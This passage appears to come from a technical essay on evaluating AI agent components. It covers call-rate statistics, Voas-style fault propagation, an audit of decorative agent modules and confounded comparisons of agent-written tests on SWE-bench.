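A skill can pass the 60-trial test by luck, and Lee and colleagues may rewrite a skill that fails and test it again. They therefore plan to run 60 new trials after all the skills have passed, and to use only those for later comparisons. Anyone who tunes a component until it gets called should also measure its call rate on new runs, because the runs that ended the tuning will make the rate look too high.

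These bounds cover only chance variation across repeated trials of a given task, not a change of tasks. If the agent in the earlier reviewing example kept its calling rates for easy and hard tasks but faced 180 easy tasks and 20 hard ones, its overall calling rate would fall from 50% to 26%.

### Shares of runs and shares of steps

Published usage figures don't always have the same denominator. SkillAny, an agent for web tasks, turns parts of its past successes into skills and offers the model up to five that seem relevant at every step. *SkillAny* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model, GPT-4.1, used a skill instead of an ordinary action, such as a click, in 56% of steps on shopping tasks, 53% on maps, 47% on site administration, 38% on Reddit and 31% on GitLab.

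These figures are averages of the percentages for each task. If the agent uses a skill in one of two steps on one task and in none of ten steps on another, the average is 25%, although only one step in twelve (8%) uses a skill. The figures also don't show how many runs included at least one skill. The 31% for GitLab could come from moderate use in every run or from heavy use in a third of them.

Li and colleagues' percentages include early tasks, when the agent had not yet learned any skills. This lowers the percentages and mixes runs in which the model declined a skill with runs in which it had none to choose. Their instructions also tell the model to prefer a skill when one fits. The percentages are good evidence that SkillAny's skills operate in all five areas, but agents with a different model, instructions or tasks may use skills much less.

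### Turning an expected call into a test

Developers can check automatically for a call they expect. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026) describes tests of this kind used at Google, called behavioral evaluations. In its example, the agent gets a question about the weather in Mountain View, California, and fails the test if it answers without calling web search. A developer who sees this test fail knows which call the agent didn't make, whereas a drop in an overall benchmark score could have many causes.

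The test checks only the names of the tools the agent called, so a search that returned an error could apparently still pass. A stricter version would check that the model received search results, and perhaps that the temperature in the answer matched them.

Mullen and Gunderman recommend running such tests in batches and watching the overall pass rate, because one run is too noisy a basis for accepting or rejecting a change. Like Anthropic, they advise against requiring a fixed sequence of calls on complex tasks. They present these tests as a complement to full benchmarks, which is the right role for them, because an agent can search every time and still give the wrong forecast.

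### When the trace contains no calls

Suppose a team runs its agent 60 times and never sees a call to a certain skill. If the true rate of runs with a call were 5%, the chance of seeing none in 60 runs would be just under 5%, so the rate on those tasks is probably below 5%. The same calculation gives an upper bound of 26% after 10 runs without a call and 1.5% after 200. For larger numbers of runs, the bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of runs.

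A trace with no calls to a skill is evidence that the model ignores it only if the model could have called the skill and the trace would have shown the call. The harness may never have offered the skill, for example because the file was in the wrong folder. The model may have read the file through a shell command that the team didn't count, or a helper agent may have opened it in a separate trace. Before concluding that the model ignores the skill, the team should look for the skill's name in the stored input and then call it deliberately once to see how a call is recorded.

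If the records are complete and show no calls to the skill, its body can't have influenced those runs through the model, provided the harness has no other way of putting that text in the input.

The skill may still have made a difference. Its name and description were in the model's input every time, and a model given "run the test suite after each change" in a list of skills might run the tests without opening the skill. Lee and colleagues plan to test for this kind of influence. They will give an agent a task that doesn't mention running tests or updating the notes inside the code, with and without a skill for doing so, and count how often the agent does it anyway, whether or not it opened the skill. A difference would show that having the skill available has an effect, but not whether the effect comes from the description or the body.

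### The run that didn't happen

Even a more detailed record of a run can't show what would have happened without the component. For example, if an agent opens the skill for reading request headers and writes code that works, the trace looks the same whether or not the agent would have written working code without the skill.

The agent's own explanation doesn't show what would have happened without the skill either. If the model writes that the skill was helpful, it does so in a run where it had the skill, with no record of the alternative. Lee and colleagues use the agent's comments and any summaries of its reasoning to investigate puzzling trials, but none of their main results depend on them.

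Reading more traces doesn't help in itself, because each one lacks a comparison. Gao could show that deleting the return value had blocked the tests because he put it back and ran them again. The second run was informative because the rest of the code stayed the same and the tests gave stable results. Agent runs are less stable, so one pair of runs is rarely enough.

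## Components that run without influencing the result

A component can run in every trace without changing any outcome. The harness may discard the component's result, overwrite it before anything reads it, or pass it to code that ignores it. Software testers face a similar problem, since faulty code can run thousands of times without producing a wrong output.

### How a fault becomes visible

Suppose a program averages temperature readings and turns on a fan if the average is above 30 degrees. A programmer's mistake adds half a degree to the average. The faulty line runs and the stored average is wrong every time, but the fan turns on wrongly only when the true average is above 29.5 and no higher than 30.

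Voas (1992), in *PIE*, separates three probabilities: that the program executes a given section of code (execution); that the section affects the data state, meaning the values the program is holding at that moment (infection); and that the resulting data state affects the output (propagation). A fault produces a wrong output only if all three happen. In the fan program, execution and infection are certain but propagation is rare. Voas and Miller, in *Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research*, call an error "cancelled" if it is in the data state but never reaches an output.

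Separate experiments estimate the probabilities of execution, infection and propagation for a line of code. The execution experiment adds a print command at the line, runs the program on random inputs and counts how often the command runs. The infection experiment alters the line slightly and compares the data state just after it with the state the original line produces. If the line runs 1,000 times and the state differs 345 times, the estimate is 0.345. The propagation experiment halts the program just after the line, puts a random value into one variable and lets the program continue. If the output changes in 3 of 10 attempts, the estimate is 0.3.

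The propagation experiment comes closest to measuring what an assessor of agents wants to know. Voas's *A Dynamic Testing Complexity Metric* describes running the program from both the altered and the original state and counting how often the outputs differ. A very low count is evidence that the variable has little effect at that point in the program, although it may matter more elsewhere. The count also depends on how the experimenter alters the value. In the fan program, adding a tenth of a degree would almost never change the output, while adding fifty degrees usually would. The experimenter doesn't need to know the correct output, so the method is easy to automate but doesn't distinguish changes for the better from changes for the worse.

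For a particular fault, Voas, Miller and Payne (1993), in *An Empirical Comparison of a Dynamic Software Testability Metric*, multiply the three probabilities:

P(wrong output) = P(execution) × P(infection, given execution) × P(propagation, given infection).

If any factor is zero, the product is zero. They applied the method to a program of about 3,000 lines for landing a Boeing 737 automatically, which had never failed as far as NASA knew. Using 2,000 random test inputs, they made a deliberately cautious estimate of how often a fault in each of the program's 58 functions would show up in the output. The estimate was above 1% for only 15 functions. A fault in any of the other 43 could survive a lot of testing, so the program's clean record was weak evidence that those functions had no faults. The product alone doesn't show whether a function scored low because it rarely runs or because its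 values rarely matter.

### The reviewing step as a product

The same multiplication works for a useful contribution. In the invented example of the reviewing step, the factors are the share of tasks with a review (0.5), of reviews with comments (0.6), of comments followed by a changed patch (0.5), and of changed patches with a different grade (16/30). If we again ignore chance variation between runs, the share of tasks on which the reviewing step changed the grade is

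0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 16/30 = 0.08.

This is 8% of tasks, although the invocation rate was 50%. Like Voas's counts, the 8% has no direction. The grade improved on 12 of the 16 tasks and got worse on 4, so the net gain is

0.08 × (12 − 4)/16 = 0.04,

or 4 percentage points, which matches the earlier result.

The product shows where influence is lost, but raising one factor can change the others. If the harness forced a review of every patch, the first factor would rise from 0.5 to 1. The share of changed grades would double to 16% only if reviews changed grades as often on the 100 newly reviewed tasks as on those already reviewed. They probably wouldn't, because 80 of the 100 are easy and the reviewer would presumably find less to fix.

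Grading also hides some influence. Voas and Miller expect errors to vanish more often when a piece of code has a high ratio of possible inputs to possible outputs. A pass/fail grade reduces an enormous number of possible patches to two values, so it isn't surprising that 14 of the 30 changed patches got the same grade as before. Some of those 14 changes may have made the code faster or easier to read, which the grade doesn't measure.

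In *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods* (2018), Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues analyzed more than 28,000 methods (named blocks of code) in 21 open-source Java projects. They deleted the contents of one method at a time and reran the project's tests. In every project, some methods ran during the tests, but deleting their contents made no test fail. In one illustration, adding an item to a list also increases the list's version number, but the test checks only the list's length, so it still passes without the code that increases the version number.

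Such a method may still be useful, since another program might rely on the version number. Developers who looked at 101 of these methods thought only 30 deserved more testing. For agents, this means a claim that a component has no influence has to specify which outcome it doesn't influence. A memory store can't help on a benchmark that wipes the memory before each task, but it might help a user who comes back the next day.

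### An audit of 25 named mechanisms

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Computation or Merely Naming?*, looked for breaks of this kind throughout one agent system. The system is an open repository that surrounds a language model with 25 modules, most of them named after ideas from cognitive science. One has the name "theory of mind", which means reasoning about what others believe. Another has the name "global workspace", after a theory in which contents compete for a limited space and the winner goes out to the rest of the mind. For each module, the audit had four questions:

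1. What does the module compute, and on which lines of code?
2. What kind of computation is it: a real algorithm, a table of rules, a simple heuristic under a new name, a placeholder, or nothing that matches the name?
3. Does the computed value reach any output in normal operation?
4. What side effects does the module have?

A value counts as reaching an output only if it influences control flow (which instructions the program runs next) or the content the program returns. Writing the value to a log or display doesn't count unless that text can change behavior.

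None of the 25 modules fully passed. In 18 of them, the value never reached any output. Chen and colleagues rated the other seven as partial:

| Modules | What happens to the value |
|---|---|
| 4 | It appears only as decorative text or as metadata that nothing acts on |
| 1 | The module does a real computation and then discards most of it |
| 1 | The module reports its actions as successes when nothing is connected that could carry them out |
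| 1 | The module makes a real request to the language model, after computing seven other results that no code reads |

Whether a component performs a real computation is separate from whether its output reaches the result. The attention module allocates resources with a real formula, but no code used in normal operation calls it. The "mirror neurons" module matches keywords and picks from stock phrases, and its output does reach the result, but only as decoration.

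The strict test is good, but the word "decorative" leaves room for judgment. One of the four modules adds the prefix "[FIRM]" to a reply, and if we take the test literally, that prefix is part of the returned content. Calling the prefix decorative is still reasonable, because the module always receives the same input. Prompt text is harder to dismiss. Chen and colleagues list it among the forms in which the four modules reach the output, and if it goes into the language model's input, we can be less sure that the modules have no influence.

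The verdicts came from four sessions of a language model that could read the repository but not change it. Each verdict cites line numbers, but, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, nobody measured how often a second set of auditors would reach the same verdicts. They also don't name the repository, and they release the audit log only on request, so outsiders can't open the code and check. The audit shows that a system can have many advertised mechanisms, almost none of which affect what it does. Chen and colleagues don't claim that the system is typical, and the figure of 18 in 25 shouldn't be read as a rate for agents in general.

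### Three ways for a component to idle

Chen and colleagues describe three patterns in which a component looks active but contributes nothing. The Python snippets below are simplified illustrations, not the audited code.

In the "connected-but-never-called" pattern, a component holds a reference to other components but never uses it. The system's "thalamic filter", for example, is connected to four modules that it should be able to consult, but it uses a fixed table to decide where each signal goes.

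```python
class ThalamicFilter:
    def connect(self, modules):
        self.modules = modules            # stores the four modules

    def route(self, signal):
        return ROUTING_TABLE[signal.kind] # never uses self.modules
```

A diagram of this code would show four connections. When Chen and colleagues ran the filter, it called the four modules zero times.

A "called-but-inert" component runs but changes nothing. The module for coordinating the brain's two hemispheres has a method for broadcasting messages that contains only `pass`, a Python statement that does nothing. Another method is supposed to adjust the balance between the hemispheres, but five different settings all produced a balance of 0.5.

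```python
def broadcast(self, message):
    pass

def balance(self, setting):
    return 0.5                            # the setting makes no difference
```

A trace that recorded calls by name would show messages going out and the balance being adjusted.

In the remaining pattern, "called-but-content-blind", a component runs and returns a result but never reads what it is supposed to assess. For example, the global workspace assigns each module a fixed importance, when it should compare the contents of the modules and pick the most important.

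```python
def capture(self, module):
    return {"importance": 0.7}            # never reads module.content
```

Chen and colleagues gave the workspace 200 different sets of module contents, and it returned the same "consciousness score", 0.3867, every time. A single score would have looked like a measurement, since it has four decimal places and falls in a plausible range.

Content-blind components need more care than inert ones because they can still influence the result. For example, a reviewer might send back "check the edge cases again" whatever the patch contains, and the agent may then find a real bug. The reviewer would have changed the outcome without reading the patch, and a team could replace it with one fixed sentence. Distinguishing the effect of a component's content from the effect of its presence requires a placebo control, a version of the component that keeps its form but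 carries no useful content. This question doesn't arise in the audited system because, according to Chen and colleagues, the workspace's value doesn't reach any output.

### Why ordinary tools miss this

Reachability analysis checks whether some chain of calls leads from a program's entry point to a given piece of code. A profiler records which code runs and how much time or memory it takes. The broadcast method is reachable and it runs, but neither tool checks whether it changes anything afterwards. Neither would flag the global workspace, because finding the defect requires looking at which inputs the function reads.

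In the "connected-but-never-called" pattern, the thalamic filter never calls the four modules, so a count of its calls to them would show zero. Chen and colleagues therefore go too far in saying that all three patterns are invisible to both kinds of tool. They describe this pattern as the closest to dead code, the long-established term for code that never runs or whose result nothing uses.

Some profilers also look for wasted work. Su, Wang and colleagues (2019) explain in *Pinpointing Performance Inefficiencies in Java* that ordinary profilers find the busiest code without showing whether its work is useful. A loop that keeps computing the exponential of the same number can score well on a common measure of processor efficiency. Their tool, JXPerf, looks for "dead stores", where a program overwrites a value in memory before reading it, and "silent stores", where it writes a value that was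 already there. JXPerf slowed programs by only 7%.

A program that writes 0.3867 to the same place 200 times would produce silent stores, so a tool like JXPerf could draw attention to a content-blind score. But JXPerf works on Java programs, and the audited system is in Python. Storing a value that the program later copies into a log isn't a dead store either, because the program reads the value to copy it. Wasted work is also common in ordinary software, so finding some proves little. Jantz and Kulkarni report in *Understand and Categorize Dynamically Dead Instructions for Contemporary Architectures* that researchers have found that a surprisingly large share of the instructions processors execute produce values the program never uses.

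### Tracing a value to the output

A better method for this purpose is to work backwards from a chosen output value to the statements that affect it. Programmers call this set of statements a slice. Schuler and Zeller (2011), in *Assessing Oracle Quality with Checked Coverage*, use slices to measure how good a set of tests is. Ordinary coverage counts every statement the tests execute, while their measure, checked coverage, counts only those that influence a value the tests check. *Where Tests Fall Short* uses the term "oracle gaps" for statements that tests execute but that don't influence the result of any check.

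An assessor can also trace forwards from a component, as the audit did. They start with the value the component returns, find every place that reads it, and follow what those places produce until the value reaches an output or every path ends. The nine-state controller, one of the audited modules, computes a set of adjustments and discards them before returning. Chen and colleagues confirmed this by altering the discarded parts, which left the module's output identical to the last bit.

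In most agents, an assessor can trace data through the code only as far as the language model's input. To find out whether the reviewer's comments affect the patch, the assessor needs an experiment like Voas's, repeated over several runs, that alters or removes the comments and checks whether the patch changes.

A component whose value never reaches the output still uses time and money, and it can also disturb other parts of the system, so the audit included a separate question about side effects. The system's "holographic memory" turns each item into a number and uses that number to reseed Python's random number generator, although it is supposed to store similar items close together. Its stored values reach no output, but the whole program shares the generator, so storing an item changes the random numbers that other modules draw next. In the experiment, another module's draw changed from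 0.3238 to 0.5356. Deleting the memory could therefore change the behavior of a module that has no visible connection to it.

### Sixty-one predictions

Chen and colleagues followed the code reading with experiments on 11 of the 25 modules and on one module of a second system. They fixed numerical criteria in writing before collecting the data for each experiment. The results confirmed 53 of the 61 criteria, partly confirmed 2, and falsified 5. The remaining criterion was worded too ambiguously to decide.

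Most of the 53 are correct predictions of a defect. For example, the causal reasoning module is supposed to work out which of two things causes the other. Chen and colleagues had read that it decides by whether the correlation is positive or negative, which carries no information about the direction of causation. On artificial data with known answers, it was right exactly half the time. The "active inference" module is named after a theory in which a mind minimizes a quantity called free energy. When the module ran on its own for 200 cycles, free energy didn't change.

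No experiment contradicted a verdict from the code reading, but this gives the figure of 18 only limited support. The experiments covered only 9 of those 18 modules, so the verdicts on the other 9 depend entirely on the language-model auditors. Chen and colleagues also chose the 11 tested modules partly because they were prominent and easy to test. Even if the sample had been random, agreement on all 11 would only show, with 95% confidence, that the auditors are right more than about 76% of the time. Several experiments also tested something other than whether a module's results reach an output. For example, the causal module was right half the time, which shows that it doesn't do what it is named for, but its answers could still reach an output.

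Chen and colleagues revised the protocol for the nine-state controller twice after seeing pilot data, and revised a criterion in the planner's protocol once. They disclose the changes to both protocols and describe the controller's protocol as weaker than the fully fixed ones.

They sort the 12 tested modules into five classes of failure:

| Class | What is wrong | Modules | Prospect of repair |
|---|---|---|---|
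| Pipeline defect | A real algorithm, cut off by faulty connecting code | Nine-state controller, planner, the second system's module | Good, with two repairs tested |
| Algorithm defect | The mathematics is wrong | "Dopamine system" | Moderate, with one partial repair |
| Definitional absence | The operation that defines the concept is missing | Causal reasoning, active inference | None without writing it anew |
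| Silent side effect | The module disturbs unrelated parts | Holographic memory | Probably contained, untested |
| Unreachable, badly wired or fed constants | The computation never receives real inputs | Intuition, global workspace, thalamic filter, hemispheres, attention | Mixed, untested |

The classes are useful because they distinguish a component that needs a one-line change from one that nobody has written. The "dopamine system", which is meant to learn to predict rewards, falls in between. Its update rule multiplied the old estimate by about 1.4 each time, so the estimates grew without limit. After a repair the estimates converged, but the module still did worse than the textbook method.

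The classes are less distinct than Chen and colleagues suggest. They call them mutually exclusive, but also write that the content-blind modules in the last class belong with those that lack the defining operation. Because the scheme is based on 12 modules in five classes, it is a reasonable starting list but not an established taxonomy.

### Two repairs

Everything failed the audit, which may mean that the audit was too harsh. To check, Chen and colleagues repaired two modules described in the audit as real algorithms with faulty connections, and tested whether they then worked.

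The planner searches for a sequence of steps from a starting state to a goal. As shipped, it couldn't solve the example in its own documentation, which starts at a complexity of 12 and aims for 5. It got stuck at 7 because a check that should have limited the number of steps compared the limit with the accumulated cost instead. It solved one of 36 tasks. Chen and colleagues fixed four defects and predicted that the planner would then solve all 36, but it solved 23. They then found and fixed a fifth defect, in the code that recognizes states the search has already visited, and the planner solved all 36.

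The repairs clearly worked on those tasks, taking the planner from 1 task to 36, and the scores are exact because the planner involves no randomness. But Chen and colleagues wrote the tasks themselves and tested the planner by itself, so the result doesn't show that the agent would do better with the repaired planner, or that the planner's plans would reach the agent's output. The name "least-action planner", after a principle in physics, is also still wrong, because the planner's search never used the "action" term and the repairs didn't change that.

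Chen and colleagues connected one of the nine-state controller's discarded adjustments, and the error on a test task fell by 52%, from 2.61 to 1.26. Connecting it a different way slightly increased the error. They chose a task that suits the mechanism. The figures come from a single training run, so a different starting point might give a different improvement.

Both repairs show that the audit can distinguish some broken components from components that were never there. They don't show that it can identify a component that works in place, because it found none in the main system.

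### A sound test that the live system never used

The second system, Aura, connects a language model to 41 modules based on theories of consciousness. Unusually, its developer publishes criteria that would count against its claims. Chen and colleagues closely examined one module, which estimates φ (phi), a quantity from integrated information theory meant to capture how far a system works as a whole rather than as separate parts.

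Random noise can produce a positive φ by chance, so Aura includes a significance test. The test shuffles the recorded history to destroy any dependence between the parts, computes φ again, and checks whether the original value stands out. When Chen and colleagues ran this test on its own, it correctly gave noise an integration score of 0.000 and strongly connected parts scores of 0.84 to 0.91.

Aura never used the test in live operation. The code that attaches the test looks up the relevant history in a table with entries for only two of four possible sources. The source that won in these runs wasn't in the table, so the code returned without attaching the test or reporting an error. Aura then fell back on a much weaker rule that counts any φ above zero as integrated, so noise passed with scores between 0.42 and 0.46.

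The table entries are missing from the code, but it is less certain that this matters on a user's machine, because Aura targets Apple's processors and Chen and colleagues ran it on an ordinary processor with parts of the system disabled. A different source might win on Apple hardware. They also checked the other 40 modules only briefly, so Aura shows that a pipeline defect can occur in a second, more carefully documented system, but not how common such defects are.

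In Voas's terms, the significance test failed at execution because the live system never called it, whereas the global workspace ran but nothing used its value. Direct tests of the significance function would have given correct results every time, so finding the gap required checking whether the live system called it.

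## Why runs that used a component cannot simply be compared with runs that did not

A team with stored traces can compare the success rates of runs that called a component and runs that didn't, without doing any new runs. But the agent didn't choose at random when to call the component, so the difference may reflect task difficulty as well as the component's effect, as in the invented example of the reviewing step.

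### A helpful reviewer that looks harmful

Suppose the 200 runs with the reviewing step switched on ended like this:

| Tasks | Successes with a review | Successes without a review |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 19 of 20 (95%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Hard | 39 of 80 (49%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| All | 58 of 100 (58%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |

The reviewer added 8 successes, even though reviewed runs succeeded 22 percentage points less often than unreviewed ones. When the team switched the review step off and repeated the tasks, the 100 tasks that had received a review produced only 50 successes, down from 58. A team that looked only at the bottom row might well remove the reviewer by mistake.

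The 22-point gap is the sum of two differences:

58 − 80 = (58 − 50) + (50 − 80) = 8 − 30 = −22.

The 8 is the reviewer's effect on the tasks it reviewed. The −30 comes from the agent's tendency to send harder tasks for review. With the step off, it solves 50 of the tasks it would have sent and 80 of the others. The traces of the original runs give only the total of −22.

The reviewed runs did better on easy tasks and better on hard tasks, but worse overall. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

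The bias can also make a component seem more useful than it is. If an agent opens its memory store only when it recognizes a familiar problem, the runs that used the memory will look good even if the stored notes are useless.

### Adjusting for difficulty

The usual remedy is to compare easy tasks with easy tasks and hard tasks with hard tasks. The unreviewed runs succeeded on 90% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones. If the reviewed tasks had gone the same way without a review, the number of successes would have been

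20 × 0.90 + 80 × 0.40 = 50.

They actually produced 58, so the adjusted estimate is a gain of 8 points on the reviewed tasks, which is correct. (This is the effect of use. Spread over all 200 tasks it becomes the 4-point effect of availability calculated earlier.)

The adjustment works in this example because the reviewed hard tasks were no harder than the unreviewed ones. There is little reason to expect that with real tasks. The agent reads the bug report and the code, not the team's label, and it may ask for a review on exactly the hard tasks that are going badly.

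Suppose the agent would have solved only 20 of the 80 reviewed hard tasks without help, instead of 32. The reviewer would then have added 19 successes on hard tasks and 1 on easy ones, for a gain of 20. If the agent would have solved 45 of the hard tasks without help, the reviewer would have reduced successes on hard tasks by 6 and added 1 on easy ones, for a net loss of 5. The table of results would be identical in all three cases, so no calculation based on it can distinguish them.

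Finer labels help somewhat. A team could group tasks by project, the size of the correct fix, or how often other agents solve them. But each narrower group contains fewer runs, and some groups may have no comparison. If the agent requested a review on every hard task, there would be no unreviewed hard tasks to compare with.

The measure of difficulty also has to be based on information from before the component could act. The number of steps in the run is unsuitable, even though hard tasks take longer, because a good reviewer might shorten the run by catching a mistake early. Comparing only runs of equal length would then hide part of the reviewer's benefit.

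### Difficulty that nobody measured

The available measures of task difficulty can badly underestimate how hard a task is for agents. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) studied 9,374 runs by 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug reports that software engineers had checked for quality. All 19 agents failed on twelve tasks for which the correct fix changes at most ten lines in one file. Human annotators had estimated that four of these tasks would take under 15 minutes and the other eight under an hour.

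Mehtiyev and Assunção compared these twelve tasks with 25 that had similarly small fixes and that every agent solved. They tested 90 features of the tasks and found five that differed at the 5% significance level. Chance alone would produce four or five such differences, but two of the five were strong enough that they are unlikely to be due to chance. None of the five described the size of the fix. Adjusting for patch size or for the annotators' estimates would therefore have counted these twelve tasks as easy, and any component that agents happened to call while working on them would have looked worse than it was.

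After reading the runs of the best agents, Mehtiyev and Assunção concluded that in ten of the twelve tasks the agent had repaired a symptom or misjudged the scope of the fix. Some tasks may also be nearly impossible because their tests or descriptions are flawed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's models did not solve consistently. Engineers found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. One task's tests import a function by a name that the description never mentions, so an agent that doesn't guess the name fails even if its fix is correct, however many components it calls.

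Run length also complicates the comparison, because an agent that keeps going has more opportunities to call each of its tools. For every one of the 19 agents, failed runs were on average between 14% and 112% longer than successful ones, so they will tend to contain more calls to almost any tool. But when Mehtiyev and Assunção compared different agents on the same tasks, the successful agents took more steps. On the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, successful agents averaged 44.0 steps and unsuccessful ones 39.6.

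The reversal suggests that much of the original pattern came from task difficulty, since hard tasks produce both long runs and failures. It doesn't show that longer runs cause success, because holding the task fixed meant comparing different agents, and the better agents may just happen to take more steps.

The harness, too, affects whether failed runs are longer than successful ones. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) collected 1,000 runs from four sets of tool-use tasks and also found that failed runs were longer in three of the sets. They were not longer in the fourth, where the harness ends a round as soon as the model does anything other than call a tool.

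### Do the tests that agents write help?

Coding agents often write small test programs while they work. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (February 2026, later substantially revised), Chen, Sun and colleagues asked whether these tests help to fix bugs. They are a different team from the one that audited the 25 modules. They started with 3,000 runs, in which six models each attempted all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks once. All six used mini-swe-agent, which lets the model decide whether to test anything.

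The models were the best of their families on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard in December 2025. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on that benchmark and recommended the newer SWE-bench Pro. According to OpenAI, the best models' pass rate on the public part of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Findings about the models of late 2025 may therefore not hold for their successors.

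| Model | Tasks with new test files | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

GPT-5.2 almost never wrote a test file and solved more tasks than Kimi K2 Thinking, which nearly always did. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote test files on most tasks and came first. GPT-5.2's result shows that an agent can do well on the benchmark without writing test files. But comparing the models doesn't measure how much the files help, because the models also differ in training and general ability. GPT-5.2 might have solved even more tasks if it had written tests, and Kimi K2 Thinking might have solved even fewer without them.

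Comparing solved with unsolved tasks doesn't show whether testing helped either. The agents ran tests more often on the tasks they failed to solve, 6.45 times on average against 4.82. The more obvious explanation is that failing patches led to more test runs, because an agent edits the code and tests again after each failure, which happens many times on a hard bug. But testing could also have wasted the agents' effort.

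The published counts imply that DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner solved 277 of the 442 tasks on which it wrote test files (63%) and 23 of the 58 on which it didn't (40%). This 23-point difference could make tests look more valuable than they are, because the runs without test files may include many in which the agent got stuck before it had anything to test.

The three comparisons use the same 3,000 runs, but one makes testing look unnecessary, another harmful and the third very helpful. Memory is another possible common cause. OpenAI found that all the leading models it examined could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the description for some tasks, which indicates that the models had seen those tasks in training. A model that remembers a fix is more likely to pass and has less reason to test, so runs without tests could look better even if skipping tests did not help.

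*How to "train" a surgeon?* (2026), a study of agents that interpret surgical scenes, reports how often four models called each tool in successful and failed runs, but warns that these rates "do not isolate the causal effect of a tool call". Chen and colleagues likewise presented their comparison of solved and unsolved tasks as descriptive, then changed the agents' behavior to see what would happen.

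### Asking for more tests, or fewer

Chen and colleagues changed the prompts for four models and had each model attempt the same 500 tasks again. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro could have written more tests the first time, so the new prompt told them to write at least one new test file. Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner had written test files on most tasks, so their new prompt left out a hint about testing and told them not to write test files.

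| Model | Instruction | Tasks where behavior changed as asked | Solved before and after | Change in solve rate, with 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 93.2% | 359, 359 | 0.0 (−2.8 to 2.8) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 36.8% | 371, 366 | −1.0 (−3.4 to 1.4) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write none | 68.0% | 317, 304 | −2.6 (−6.4 to 1.2) |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write none | 74.6% | 300, 291 | −1.8 (−5.8 to 2.2) |

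None of the changes in solve rate was statistically significant. Resource use changed much more for three models. GPT-5.2 produced 19.8% more output tokens (the units of text that models read and write) while solving the same number of tasks. Kimi K2 Thinking made 35.4% fewer calls to the model and read 49.0% fewer input tokens. DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner read 32.9% fewer input tokens. Gemini 3 Pro's resource use barely changed.

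The experiment can be checked against DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner's 23-point difference. The new prompt reduced the number of tasks with test files from 442 to 73. If each test file really raised the chance of success by 23 points, the model should have lost about

(442 − 73) × 0.23 ≈ 85

solved tasks. It lost 9, and even the pessimistic end of the interval is a loss of 29. The 23 points are imprecise, because only 58 tasks had no test files, but most of that difference probably didn't come from the files.

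This calculation needs the results for all 500 tasks, because looking only at the 373 where the instruction got DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner to stop writing test files would bring back the original problem. On those 373 tasks the model gained 28 successes and lost 49, a net loss of 21, while on the other 127 it gained 12. But the model's first runs with test files had succeeded more often than its first runs without them. If some of those successes were lucky, a second attempt would lose some of them under any prompt.

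### What the prompt experiment leaves open

The instructions applied only to new test files. In every condition the agents could still run the project's existing tests or check a value with a one-line command. An agent that stopped creating test files may have done the same checking in another way, so the results don't measure how well it would do without any checks.

Compliance was also partial. Kimi K2 Thinking still wrote test files on 151 of the 500 tasks after being told not to, which would dilute any effect of removing them. Gemini 3 Pro's figure is only 36.8% because there were just 190 tasks on which it had written no test file, and it began to do so on 184 of them. These counts depend on how the researchers recognize a test file. For GPT-5.2, the reported share of tasks that changed rose from 64.4% in the first version of the study to 93.2% in the revision, while the number of solved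 tasks stayed the same.

A difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the interval includes both a small gain and a loss of 6.4 points, which would matter to most users. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show that the agents are equally effective with fewer tests.

Their experiment has one run per task in each condition, and single runs are noisy. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran each of twelve agent configurations ten times on SWE-bench Verified. With nothing changed between runs, the best and worst scores of a configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The median standard deviation was 1.5 points. If that figure applies to Kimi K2 Thinking, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of

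√(1.5² + 1.5²) ≈ 2.1 points,

so a drop of 2.6 points would be unremarkable even if the prompt had no effect. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point change reliably takes about nine runs of each version, and a 1-point change 36.

Noise also makes it hard to interpret changes on individual tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 359 tasks under both prompts, but 27 of its original successes became failures and 27 failures became successes. The instruction to write tests may have helped on some tasks and hurt on others, but rerunning the original prompt might have changed just as many results. Without such a rerun, we can't tell whether the instruction caused the changes.

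The prompt may not have been the only thing that changed. The first runs came from the public leaderboard, and some used a different release of mini-swe-agent or reached the model through a different service. In the first version of the study, Chen and colleagues wrote that the experiment quantified causal effects. In the revision, they report observed differences between conditions and don't attribute them to the prompt alone. The more cautious reading is right, although these other changes are unlikely to have hidden a large effect in all four models.

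### Forbidding agents to run tests

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, went further and told agents not to run any tests or project scripts. They also left the project's required packages uninstalled so that many attempts to run code would fail. Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode each tried 200 tasks, half from SWE-bench Verified and half from SWE-bench Lite.

| Agent | Tasks (100 each) | Solved without running tests | Solved with no restriction |
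|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Lite | 63 | 64 |
| Claude Code | Verified | 64 | 67 |
| Codex | Lite | 74 | 73 |
| Codex | Verified | 73 | 75 |
| OpenCode | Lite | 7 | 6 |
| OpenCode | Verified | 13 | 14 |

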